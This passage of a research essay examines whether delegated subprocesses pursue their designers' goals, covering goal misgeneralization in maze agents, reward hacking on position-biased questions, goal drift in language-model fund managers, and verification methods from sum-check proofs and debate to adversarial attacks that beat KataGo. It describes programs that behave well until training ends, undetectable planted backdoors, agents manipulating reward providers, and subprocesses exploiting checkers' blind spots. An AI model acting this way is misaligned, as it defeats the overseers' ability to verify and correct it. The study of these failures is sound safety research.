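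The reward does differ from the values inside the network, but this is weak evidence for the alignment argument. The network still plans how to put boxes on targets, and its preference for short paths comes from how it plans, not from the values it gives those paths. The study doesn't show a clear case of a conflicting aim, which would be a network that planned competently towards something its designers didn't want. Researchers have found trained agents that pursue the wrong target in new situations, but that behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent searches for the target or follows a habit.

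### Whether saving computation was the cause

The race between paths looks like the kind of shortcut that limited computation would favour. The network doesn't have to add up the length of each path, because the order in which the paths connect gives the answer. But nobody has tested whether limited computation produced the shortcut, and gradient descent might simply have reached it first.

Bush and colleagues followed their network through the first 50 million steps of training and found that its plans became readable at about the same time as it began to solve more levels when given extra time to think. This supports the view that the extra time improves the plans. It doesn't show that a shortage of computation led the network to plan, because the network had the same amount of computation per move throughout training. They also found signs of planning in similar networks, both those that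 ran through their layers once per move and those that did so more often. Planning therefore occurs under more than one computation budget, but this comparison doesn't show whether the budget affects what a network plans for.

The closest evidence is Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird, which benefited from a taste for novelty only when its thinking was limited. The researchers chose the bird's reward themselves, so the experiment shows that a limited agent can benefit from a different aim, but not that training will give it one. A direct test would train many networks on the same task with different amounts of computation, then compare the objectives that their planning serves. Sokoban would be a good first task because researchers can already read the values the network assigns to paths. If saving computation favours proxies, the networks with the least computation should have the values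 that differ most from the reward.

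## Whether delegated processes follow when the goal changes

A tester can check whether a subprocess is goal-sensitive without reading the values inside it. The tester changes the goal, or puts the agent in a situation where two possible goals call for different actions, and observes whether its behaviour changes and how soon. Researchers have studied this in programs built from subtasks, in rats and people, and in trained networks.

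### Two doors and a target

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a programmer divides a task into subtasks and the program learns from rewards how to do each one. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* distinguishes two standards. A program is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward that the division into subtasks allows. It is recursively optimal if it does each subtask, considered on its own, as well as possible given how it does the subtasks below it.

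Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a target outside in as few steps as possible. The near door is 2 steps from the robot and 12 from the target. The far door is 5 steps from each. If the first subtask is only to leave the room, the robot takes the near door and walks 14 steps. This route is recursively optimal because no other route leaves the room sooner. The hierarchically optimal route goes through the far door and takes 10 steps.

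The programmer can restore the better route by giving each door a penalty equal to the distance remaining from it, 12 for the near door and 5 for the far one. The totals are then 14 and 10, so the subtask chooses the far door. Dietterich makes the same fix in a similar maze, where the correct values for the two doors are −2 and −6.

But computing those distances means solving the part of the problem that the subtask was supposed to ignore. Thomas Dean and Shieau-Hong Lin published an algorithm in 1995 that starts with guessed values, solves the subtasks, corrects the values and repeats. They proved that it ends with a hierarchically optimal program. Dietterich points out that this repetition doesn't always take less time than solving the undivided problem. He instead gave every acceptable ending a value of 0 and every other ending a large fixed penalty, which worked very well on the problems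 he tried.

The penalties can also go out of date. If the target moves to a place 3 steps from the near door and 10 from the far one, a robot with the old penalties still takes the far door and walks 15 steps instead of 5. The cruder subtask, which only had to leave the room, would happen to take the 5-step route. The penalties made the subtask work better for the original goal, but it will follow a new goal only if someone recalculates them.

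A more lasting repair is to make the destination one of the subtask's inputs. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that Dietterich's method lets a designer do this for selected subtasks, so that the choice of exit can depend on where the agent is going. The subtask then has more to learn. In a room of 50 squares with 20 possible targets, it has to learn what to do in 1,000 combinations of square and target instead of just 50 squares. Dietterich prefers recursive optimality because a subtask that ignores its context can leave out most of the information about the world, and other parts of the program can reuse it.

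Earlier researchers had missed the problem because their subtasks could end in only one way, like a room with a single door. When subtasks can end in several ways, Dietterich found it easy to mistakenly define them so that they undo each other's work, as in the stair-builder example. If a robot has to leave two rooms in turn, and leaving the second room by any door counts as success, it may go back through the door it came in by, leave the first room again, and repeat this forever.

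The program can also reconsider at every step instead of letting each subtask run to its end. It then has to learn values for every situation at every level, which takes more exploration, computation and memory. Dietterich found that the improvement justified these extra resources in many problems.

### Rats that keep pressing

Psychologists test whether an animal's behavior depends on its goals by making a reward unattractive, a method called outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with illness. In such a test, the rat can press the lever but gets no pellets, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. If it presses less than rats that still want the pellets, it must be combining two things it learned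 separately, that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants them.

Moderately trained rats press a lever less once they no longer want the food it delivers. After much more training, they often keep pressing for food they would refuse to eat, which psychologists call a habit. Habits depend on more than the amount of practice. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit when the lever is always available. When pressing worked only during a 30-second tone, rats still pressed less for devalued food after about 1,054 rewarded presses.

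In that procedure the rats earned food during only about half of the tones. When Bouton and colleagues arranged for rats to earn at least one pellet during every tone, a habit formed, even though the total number of rewards was the same. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its result is predictable. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, habits formed whether or not the reward was predictable, and Bouton can't fully explain why.

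Habits in rats can also be reversible. Bouton reviews experiments in which an unexpected reward or a move to a different box made the rats' actions depend again on what they wanted. On this evidence, practice suppresses goal-directed choice without erasing it.

Even in rats, long practice doesn't always produce a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, meaning they became less frequent once their reward lost value. In one of these studies, rats learned two actions for two different foods.

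### The search for habits in people

Habits are harder to induce in people, at least in a laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five experiments that failed to do so. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to the left or right wrist. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes and told the students. Responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74%, and responses to the other signal fell by 2%. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal adapted about as well as those who had practised twice.

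The second experiment used unpleasant noises, with 4, 48 or 96 practice trials per signal. Responses fell by 79% for the noise that could no longer occur and rose by 1% for the other noise. The people with the most practice were no less flexible than those with the least. In the third experiment, people won coins for pressing the right key, and then a "stock market crash" gave some of the coins a negative value. People adapted as well to signals they had seen 160 times as to signals they had seen 32 times.

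In their last two experiments, de Wit and colleagues tried to repeat the only published success in people, a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. Tricomi's group trained people for one day or three to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack. Neither de Wit and colleagues nor two later groups could reproduce this result. The later groups found that many people kept pressing after one day of training as well as after three, and concluded that one day was enough to create a habit.

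*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may want to take food home, or may press because there is nothing else to do. The researchers therefore used money instead of snacks, and made one of the two outcomes a loss. Among 107 people, three days of training had no more effect than one, and far fewer people than in the snack studies kept pressing as if from habit. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the new rules. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two earlier groups, and again found more apparent habits among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well.

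The other standard test reverses the effect of the action, so that pressing prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test doesn't reveal the expected habits either.

Habits do appear when people have too little time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave the old, practised response when they had to answer very quickly, but the correct one when they had longer to prepare. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* uses a related measure, the extra time people need to switch to a new response after a reward loses its value. This measure could detect a habit even when the person overrides it.

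Laboratory training may also be too short to form habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that repetition made people's responses feel more automatic but not more habitual, and suggests that measurable habits may need weeks or months of practice. The human experiments are therefore weak evidence about a routine that someone has followed for years.

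### When planning is worth the time

Neuroscientists often explain such results by supposing that the brain has two ways of choosing. One stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result. The other keeps a model of what leads to what and uses it to work out the best action. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the first as quick but brittle, because the stored values adjust only gradually after a change. For example, a rat's stored value for pressing might be 1 when the pellets become worthless. If each new experience moves that value a tenth of the remaining way to zero, it takes seven experiences to fall below 0.5. A planner that knows it no longer wants pellets can stop pressing at once.

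The brain then needs some way to decide which method to use. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that control goes to whichever method has the less uncertain value estimates. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* summarizes this account. In later models, including one by Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman in 2017, the brain chooses by comparing the benefits and drawbacks of each method.

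*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* compares the benefit of planning with the rewards an animal could have earned in the same time. A rat that gets a pellet every 10 seconds by habit gives up 0.2 pellets if it plans for 2 seconds, so planning is worthwhile only if the resulting choice earns, on average, over 0.2 pellets more than the habitual one. This again uses the value of computation, here to decide whether to think before a single choice.

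The rat can't know exactly what it would gain by planning unless it plans, so the comparison needs a substitute for the true gain. An obvious substitute is how reliable the rat's stored values have been. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* estimates reliability from a running average of recent prediction errors, which are the differences between what the agent expected and what it got. If the average error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability is 0.95. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single error of 1 raises the average to 0.145 and lowers the reliability to 0.855.

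When what the rat wants changes, there is no such error until the rat acts and gets a result. If the old values have been reliable, they therefore still determine what the rat does just when they have become wrong. A goal on standby has the same weakness. The model would also explain why surprising rewards can break a habit, although Bouton explains this by attention.

*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* finds that people tend to repeat what they have done before in the same context. A counter that goes up by one each time is enough to produce this tendency. As the count grows, planning has less influence on the choice. An observer could think the brain had calculated that planning was no longer worth the effort, but it may not be making that kind of calculation at all.

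### Networks that learned a different target

A trained network can pursue the wrong target even when nobody has changed the goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known example, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the agent got its reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the reward was correct. But in training the coin was always at the end of the level, and when the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

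In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked how many training levels must distinguish the two goals to prevent this. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner fails only on the levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

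Their first theorem shows why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose that scores range from 0 to 1, a fraction α of the training levels separate the goals, and training stops at any policy within ε of the best average score. If α is no larger than ε, training can settle on a policy that pursues the corner perfectly. If α is 0.01, ignoring the cheese lowers the average training score by at most 0.01, but it could lower the score by almost 1 in a world where the cheese is never in the corner. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not that it will.

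Ordinary training on randomly chosen levels did produce agents that pursued the wrong target. In two of three games, this happened unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished that target from the intended one. In the third game, about 1% was enough to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in the coin game.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried choosing the training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so it is trained on more of those levels. They proved in their second theorem that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will score within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels. In the cheese game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels distinguished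 the goals. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible scores exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero rate they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

In practice, a designer usually has to estimate the best possible score. In the most complicated of the three games, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, one version that used estimates did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a correct reward on the rare levels, and it can't select a level that its generator never produces. The designer therefore still has to foresee some situations, though fewer than without the method.

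Retraining an agent on a new target doesn't simply replace the old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a given shape and colour in a maze. Twelve trained on a single target, and the other 96 trained on one target for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. Brown and Young tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and scored each object based on how often the agent went to it first. The scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the calculation, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never met together in training.

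Agents trained on one target and then another still valued features of the first. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned much less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained to seek blue crosses and then red crosses can succeed in the second stage by seeking crosses, so it has little reason to learn about red. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, but the results show that an earlier goal can affect what an agent learns from a later one.

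Language models can take similar shortcuts. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose answers by their position instead of their content.

A model can also pick up the wrong preference from examples in its prompt. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) showed nine models a user's choices in which a moral value always occurred together with a superficial feature, such as formal wording. When later choices separated the two, the models followed the value less often than chance. Larger models weren't reliably better, and telling the models to follow the moral value helped only a little.

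### Agents that read their goal

Training built the maze agents' goals into their weights, but a language model usually gets its goal from its instructions, so a new instruction can take effect without retraining. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with four models from 2024 that managed a simulated investment fund. The models had to pursue profit for a while and then return to their main goal of reducing emissions.

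The longer the models had pursued profit, the less completely they switched back. They were worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones, although their instructions told them to do both. When Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the models' earlier replies with meaningless sentences, the models drifted more as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour rather than forgetting a distant instruction, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

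Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models, all from before 2026. In the version closest to outcome devaluation, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote its original instructions to tell it to minimize emissions. The GPT and Gemini models they tested switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before acting.

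The researchers sent no message announcing the change, so the models that carried on may not have noticed it. The same doubt applies to the people who kept pressing for snacks. Before concluding that a process does not respond to a goal, a tester has to establish that the new goal reached the agent.

In another version, each model took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model that had spent 32 steps reducing emissions and then failed to switch fully to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within 10 steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested each new budget accordingly, but kept the shares they had inherited, which still reflected the old goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered completely.

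### What stays fixed, and until when

These processes are insensitive to a change of goal in different ways, and different things make them update.

| Process | What stays fixed | For how long | What makes it update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subtask with stored door penalties | The penalties | Indefinitely | Solving the wider problem again |
| A rat's habit | The response to a familiar situation | Through a test without food | A surprising reward or a new setting |
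| A person's practised response | The first response they prepare | Until they have had time to think | More time |
| A trained maze agent | The features it seeks | Through millions of steps of further training, in part | Training on levels where the goals conflict |
| A language model managing a fund | The pattern of earlier choices, and old holdings | At least 10 steps in some models | Clearer instructions or, in some models, reasoning before acting |

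The rats and people seem to keep a goal-directed way of choosing alongside the habit, so they can go back to choosing by their goals. The maze agents have no input that specifies which object to seek, so a designer can redirect them only by retraining them. The language models have such an input, but their own history interferes with its effect. A designer who expects the goal to change can therefore make it an input, but this makes the learning problem larger, and the designer still has to check that the agent uses the input.

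Limited computation is clearly part of the cause in only some of these cases. Dietterich's method solves subtasks without considering their context to save work, and people fall back on old responses when they have too little time. In the maze experiments, the main cause was that few or no training levels separated the wrong target from the right one, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training helped slightly in one game. More computation at the moment of choice also helps only sometimes. Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopt a reversed goal, but the model drifted with or without reasoning in tests where it had to switch goals partway through.

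## Whether an agent can check work it could not have done itself

An agent doesn't need to know how a subprocess works if it can check the answer with much less computation than it would need to find it. Factoring is the standard example. To factor 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order, an agent needs 23 divisions to reach the first factor, 83. To check the answer, 83 × 97, it needs one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with longer numbers, and the encryption system RSA depends on it. Marcus Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that decrypting an RSA message is fast with the prime factors but extremely slow for a program that has to find them.

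Suppose an agent asks a subprocess to factor a product of two primes and checks the answer by multiplying the factors. Whatever its aim, the subprocess couldn't get a false answer accepted. It could refuse to answer, but it couldn't choose among correct answers to serve its aim, because the number splits into primes in only one way.

The problem of dividing up computing time, which Conitzer and Sandholm proved NP-complete, has the same asymmetry between finding an answer and checking it. Kalai's *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (2018) treats efficient checking as central to the P versus NP question, which asks, roughly, whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve.

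In chess, the difficulty of checking a subprocess's work depends on what it reports. Suppose each position has about 30 legal moves. If the subprocess reports a forced checkmate in three moves and supplies a reply to every defence, the agent has about 30 × 30 = 900 lines to check. Finding the mate by trying everything could take 30^5, or about 24 million, lines. But checking a forced mate in 40 moves the same way would take 30^39 lines. If the subprocess only recommends a quiet move because it gives a better position, the agent has no quick way to check that.

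### Proofs that a computation went as specified

For many long computations, the answer alone doesn't show whether it is right. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first presented in 2008) shows how a weak device, the verifier, can check such a computation by questioning the machine that did it, the prover. One of the paper's examples is a project that sends radio recordings to volunteers' computers, which look for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A dishonest volunteer could report that a recording contains nothing, and the project would gain little from volunteers if it had to repeat their work.

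The main tool is an older method called the sum-check protocol. Suppose the verifier needs the sum of g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The correct total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.

1. The prover claims that the total is 9 and sends the formula 7x + 1, which should give the sum over both values of y for any x.
2. The verifier confirms that the formula gives 1 + 8 = 9 for x = 0 and x = 1. It then picks a random value for x, say 5, for which the formula gives 36.
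3. The prover sends 16y + 10, which should equal g(5, y). The verifier confirms that this gives 10 + 26 = 36 for y = 0 and y = 1, then picks a random value for y, say 3, for which it gives 58.
4. The verifier calculates g(5, 3) itself and gets 58.

A prover that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula, such as 8x + 1, which agrees with the true one only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend 41 instead of the true value, 36. That takes another false formula, which the last step will almost certainly expose. Four cases are easy to add up directly, but 100 variables give 2^100 cases, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of g.

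Goldwasser and colleagues apply this method to a whole computation, written as a circuit whose gates each add or multiply two values from the previous layer. The values in each layer define a polynomial, and an error in any value changes the polynomial at most of its points. The verifier starts with the claimed output. At each layer, the sum-check protocol and a short further step reduce a claim about one point of that layer's polynomial to a claim about one point of the previous layer's. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier has, so it can check that claim itself.

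The verifier always accepts a correct result from an honest prover. It accepts a false result with probability at most 1/2, however much computing power the prover has, and 20 independent repetitions reduce this to below one in a million. The verifier's time is proportional to the length of the input times a factor that depends on the number of layers and the logarithm of the number of gates, which is about 40 for a trillion gates. The prover does more work than the computation requires, but its time is still polynomial in the size of the computation. Earlier protocols required more than polynomial time from the prover even for simple computations. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler built the first working system based on the new protocol in 2012.

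The verifier saves the most work when the computation can run largely in parallel. If every step depends on the one before, the circuit has about as many layers as the computation has steps, and the verifier saves little work. Later work by Kalai, Ran Raz and Ron Rothblum covers any polynomial-time computation, but it relies on cryptographic assumptions and protects only against provers with limited computing power. The circuit also needs a short description, which a trained network lacks because its weights follow no simple rule. The verifier could treat the weights as part of the input, but it would then have to read them all.

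An agent that used this method on its own parts would have to hide its random choices from them. In the example above, a prover that knew the verifier would pick x = 0 could send 8x + 1 and get a false total accepted. More fundamentally, the method proves only that the prover ran the program it was given. If that program is a mesa-optimizer, the proof shows that the output came from it, but its objective may still be wrong.

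### Two debaters that check each other

An agent may also need answers to questions for which it has no exact program. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, such as a human overseer. In one version, the first debater splits the question into smaller ones and answers each. The second debater picks an answer to dispute, and they repeat the process on that smaller question until what remains is simple enough for the judge to decide.

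Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address a weakness of this version called the obfuscated arguments problem. A can split a question into smaller ones so that exactly one of its answers is wrong and neither debater can find out which. Their example, from earlier work by Beth Barnes, is whether a number is prime. Suppose A claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime, and supports this by dividing the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and saying that none contains a factor. B can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so B knows that A is wrong about one range, but B would have to factor the number to find out which. If B picks a range at random, it will miss the error 99.9% of the time.

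In the new protocol, B instead estimates how likely each of A's answers is to be correct, and A has to show that an estimate is wrong. B can give each range a probability of 99.9%, which implies that A is wrong about one of them. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any estimate is too low or too high. In an idealized case with q smaller questions, if A uses the same trick again in the next round, it can make each of B's probabilities wrong by at most 1/q². With 1,000 questions, each probability is off by at most one in a million, and the errors add up to at most one in 1,000.

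An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The guarantee requires that small errors in the estimates don't change the main answer, so it excludes arguments in which a slight doubt about one step could change the conclusion. The judge must also be right about the simplest questions, since everything else depends on them.

### Accepting or rejecting what a searcher proposes

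Sometimes an agent can recognize a good option but doesn't have time to look for one. If it delegates the search to a subprocess and several options are acceptable, the subprocess can choose among them to suit its own aims. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) calculates how much the agent could lose this way.

In the main model, a searcher draws n candidates independently from the same probability distribution and proposes one of them. Each candidate has a nonnegative value x to the agent and a nonnegative value y to the searcher. The agent never sees the other candidates. It can't pay the searcher, and can only announce in advance which proposals it will accept. If it rejects the proposal, both get nothing.

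Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that the agent can always secure at least half the expected value of the best of the n candidates. It can do this without knowing what the searcher wants, by accepting any proposal whose value to it is above a suitable threshold. When values vary continuously, one such threshold is the value that the best candidate exceeds half the time.

The proof adds two amounts. Half the time at least one candidate passes, and the agent then gets at least the threshold value. If only one candidate passes, the searcher has to propose it, so the agent also gets that candidate's excess over the threshold. For any given candidate, the chance that none of the others passes is at least a half. On average, the agent therefore gets at least half of the threshold plus half of the sum of the candidates' average excesses. The best candidate's average value is at most twice that total.

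For example, suppose there are ten candidates, with values to the agent spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a candidate worth x to the agent is worth y = 1 − x to the searcher. The searcher will always propose the worst candidate that the agent would accept.

| What the agent does | Expected value | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for itself | 0.91 | 100% |
| Accepts anything | 0.09 | 10% |
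| Accepts only values above 0.933 | 0.48 | 53% |
| Accepts only values above 0.75 | 0.78 | 86% |

The threshold from the proof is 0.933, because the best of ten candidates exceeds that value half the time. The lower threshold does much better here, but the agent needs to know more about the situation to choose it.

No rule for accepting proposals can guarantee an agent more than half of what it would get by searching for itself. Suppose each of ten candidates has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1, and the searcher prefers the ordinary ones. An agent that searched for itself would get about 2 on average. If the agent delegates the search and accepts any candidate, the searcher proposes an ordinary one and the agent gets 1. If the agent accepts only candidates worth 100, it has about a 1% chance of getting one, so it also gets about 1 on average.

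When the agent's and the searcher's values are independent and vary continuously, the agent can secure 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, with a threshold. If the agent can also see what the proposal is worth to the searcher, it can secure nearly 74.5% when n is large, by setting a higher threshold for proposals worth more to the searcher. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) extends guarantees of this kind to a large class of search problems.

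The guarantee applies to any mesa-optimizer that fits the model, whatever its objective. But the agent has to know how many candidates the searcher considers. If the searcher in the example drew one candidate instead of ten, the chance of getting a value above 0.933 would fall from 50% to under 7%. The model also assumes that the searcher never loses by having a proposal accepted. This excludes a searcher that would prefer the agent to get nothing, and so could propose nothing.

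The agent must also judge a proposal's value correctly. A threshold on expected profit would not stop the destructive plans of Demski and Garrabrant's money-making subprocess. A searcher that can design its proposals, instead of drawing them at random, could look for plans whose harm is hard to see.

### Programs with proof that they do not overrate themselves

A program that will make a long series of decisions is harder to judge, because its value depends on everything that follows. Hutter's AIXItl is a theoretical agent that accepts such programs only with a mathematical proof. It is a limited version of AIXI, an agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so AIXItl uses only programs at most l bits long that take at most t steps per decision.

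Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward to expect if it stays in charge. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, so a program could win control by overestimating its reward. To prevent this, Hutter requires a proof that the program's estimate never exceeds the reward that AIXI's theory would predict for it. Before its first decision, AIXItl checks every string of a given length to see whether it is such a proof, then keeps the programs that have one and are not too long. For each decision, it runs all of these programs, sets the estimate to zero for any that takes too long, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

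Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well, by these estimates, as any program that fits the limits and has a short enough proof. The theorem holds whatever the programs contain. A program with its own aims can gain control only if the reward it can be proved to earn is at least as high as any rival's.

AIXItl needs on the order of 2^l × t steps for each decision. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a 13-letter word, there are roughly 10^30 programs to run. At a billion programs a second, one decision would take about 40 trillion years. The initial search for proofs would take even longer, because proofs are typically much longer than programs. So although AIXItl matches every program of a certain speed, it runs far slower than that itself, whereas a bounded-optimal program must run at that speed.

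Most of that time is spent finding programs and proofs rather than checking them. Hutter's method checks a proof in time that grows only with the square of its length, and Hutter suggests that cleverer ways of choosing programs and proving claims about them could improve performance. For instance, an agent could require each subprocess to supply its own proof. This would still exclude programs that work well but whose estimates can't be proved. Another difficulty is that AIXItl may switch programs halfway through a task, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game.

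The proof also concerns only reward. Hutter warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it. A program that did this could have a valid proof that it would earn the reward it estimated.

### How long a test would have to run

An agent that can't read a program or get a proof about it can still run it and watch what it does. Demski and Garrabrant use an example to show how little this can establish. The agent wants a program that only ever outputs 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe.

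Some programs output 1 for a very long time and then output 0. Even a very short program can count to 10^100 before it outputs a 0. Among programs of length L that ever output 0, one takes the longest to do so. Demski and Garrabrant call this time BB(L), because it is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which is the longest that a program of a given size can run before stopping. To be certain that a program of length L is safe, an agent would have to watch it output BB(L) ones in a row. The Busy Beaver function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no computer could calculate a long enough test for every L.

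Averaging over programs doesn't help. There are exponentially many programs of length L, so even if all but the slowest were trivial to test, the average time would be about BB(L) divided by an exponential, which still grows faster than any computable function. Limiting how much computation the program may use doesn't help either, because a slightly longer program can wait far longer before it outputs 0.

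The argument is about certainty and the worst program of each length. An agent that needs a program for only 1,000 steps can first test it for 1,000 steps, if the program takes no input and will behave the same way again. Programs that receive information from the world are harder to test, because the conditions in use will differ from those in the test. Demski and Garrabrant add that a program that behaves well until training ends can then make its one error when it does the most damage. They consider simulating the end of training many times during training, but expect a program to learn slowly from such tests.

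The Busy Beaver argument doesn't apply to programs that come with proofs. An agent that examined the code could often see at once that a program never outputs 0. But people can't yet understand most of what a trained network does. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a network can plant flaws that no efficient test will detect.

### Go programs that lost to weak opponents

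An agent may try to check a learned judgement by thinking further ahead, as programs that play the board game Go do. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations before it moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this search protects KataGo from the network's errors.

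"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network but couldn't read its weights. It learned to make KataGo build a large ring of stones and leave it unprotected until the attacker could capture the whole ring. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although it loses to amateurs. Human experts have used the same trick to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs without help from a computer.

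More search helped only partly. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, over 2,000 times as many as in the main tests, it still lost 72% of games. The search evaluates positions with the same network that suggests the moves, so it can repeat the network's mistake at every position where the ring is in danger.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of network, a transformer. The first two defences worked against the attacks they had been trained on, but new attackers beat all three programs. The table compares the original results with some of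 the results for the first two defences.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Tricking KataGo into giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more of them | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
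| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

People can see at once that the different rings need the same defence. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo learned a faulty way to judge whether a group is safe because it trained against itself, and an opponent with the same fault never exposes it.

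*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines a transformer with the older design. This network greatly reduced the original attacker's average success rate from 70.44%. That is weak evidence of a general defence, because Tseng and colleagues' programs also resisted old attackers before losing to new ones. In July 2026, KataGo's developers released the first official version that can use transformers. They describe the transformer models as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models, but this doesn't show whether the new models can resist the attack. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, though this was a remark and not a test.

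These results show that a checker can be far more capable than the system it faces and still miss a serious error. They don't imply that KataGo's judgement is poor in ordinary play, because the attackers won only by steering the game into positions that rarely come up otherwise. A subprocess with its own aims could exploit a checker in the same way if it could learn which mistakes the checker misses.

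### Which subprocesses an agent can check

An agent can reliably check a subprocess's work when it can specify exactly what a correct result is and test for it quickly. For example, if a network proposes a plan for solving a Sokoban puzzle, the agent can simulate the pushes and see whether every box reaches a target. A faulty plan would fail this check whatever objective the network had. The check would not be enough if the agent also wanted the shortest plan, because simulating one plan doesn't show whether there is a shorter one that the network didn't propose.

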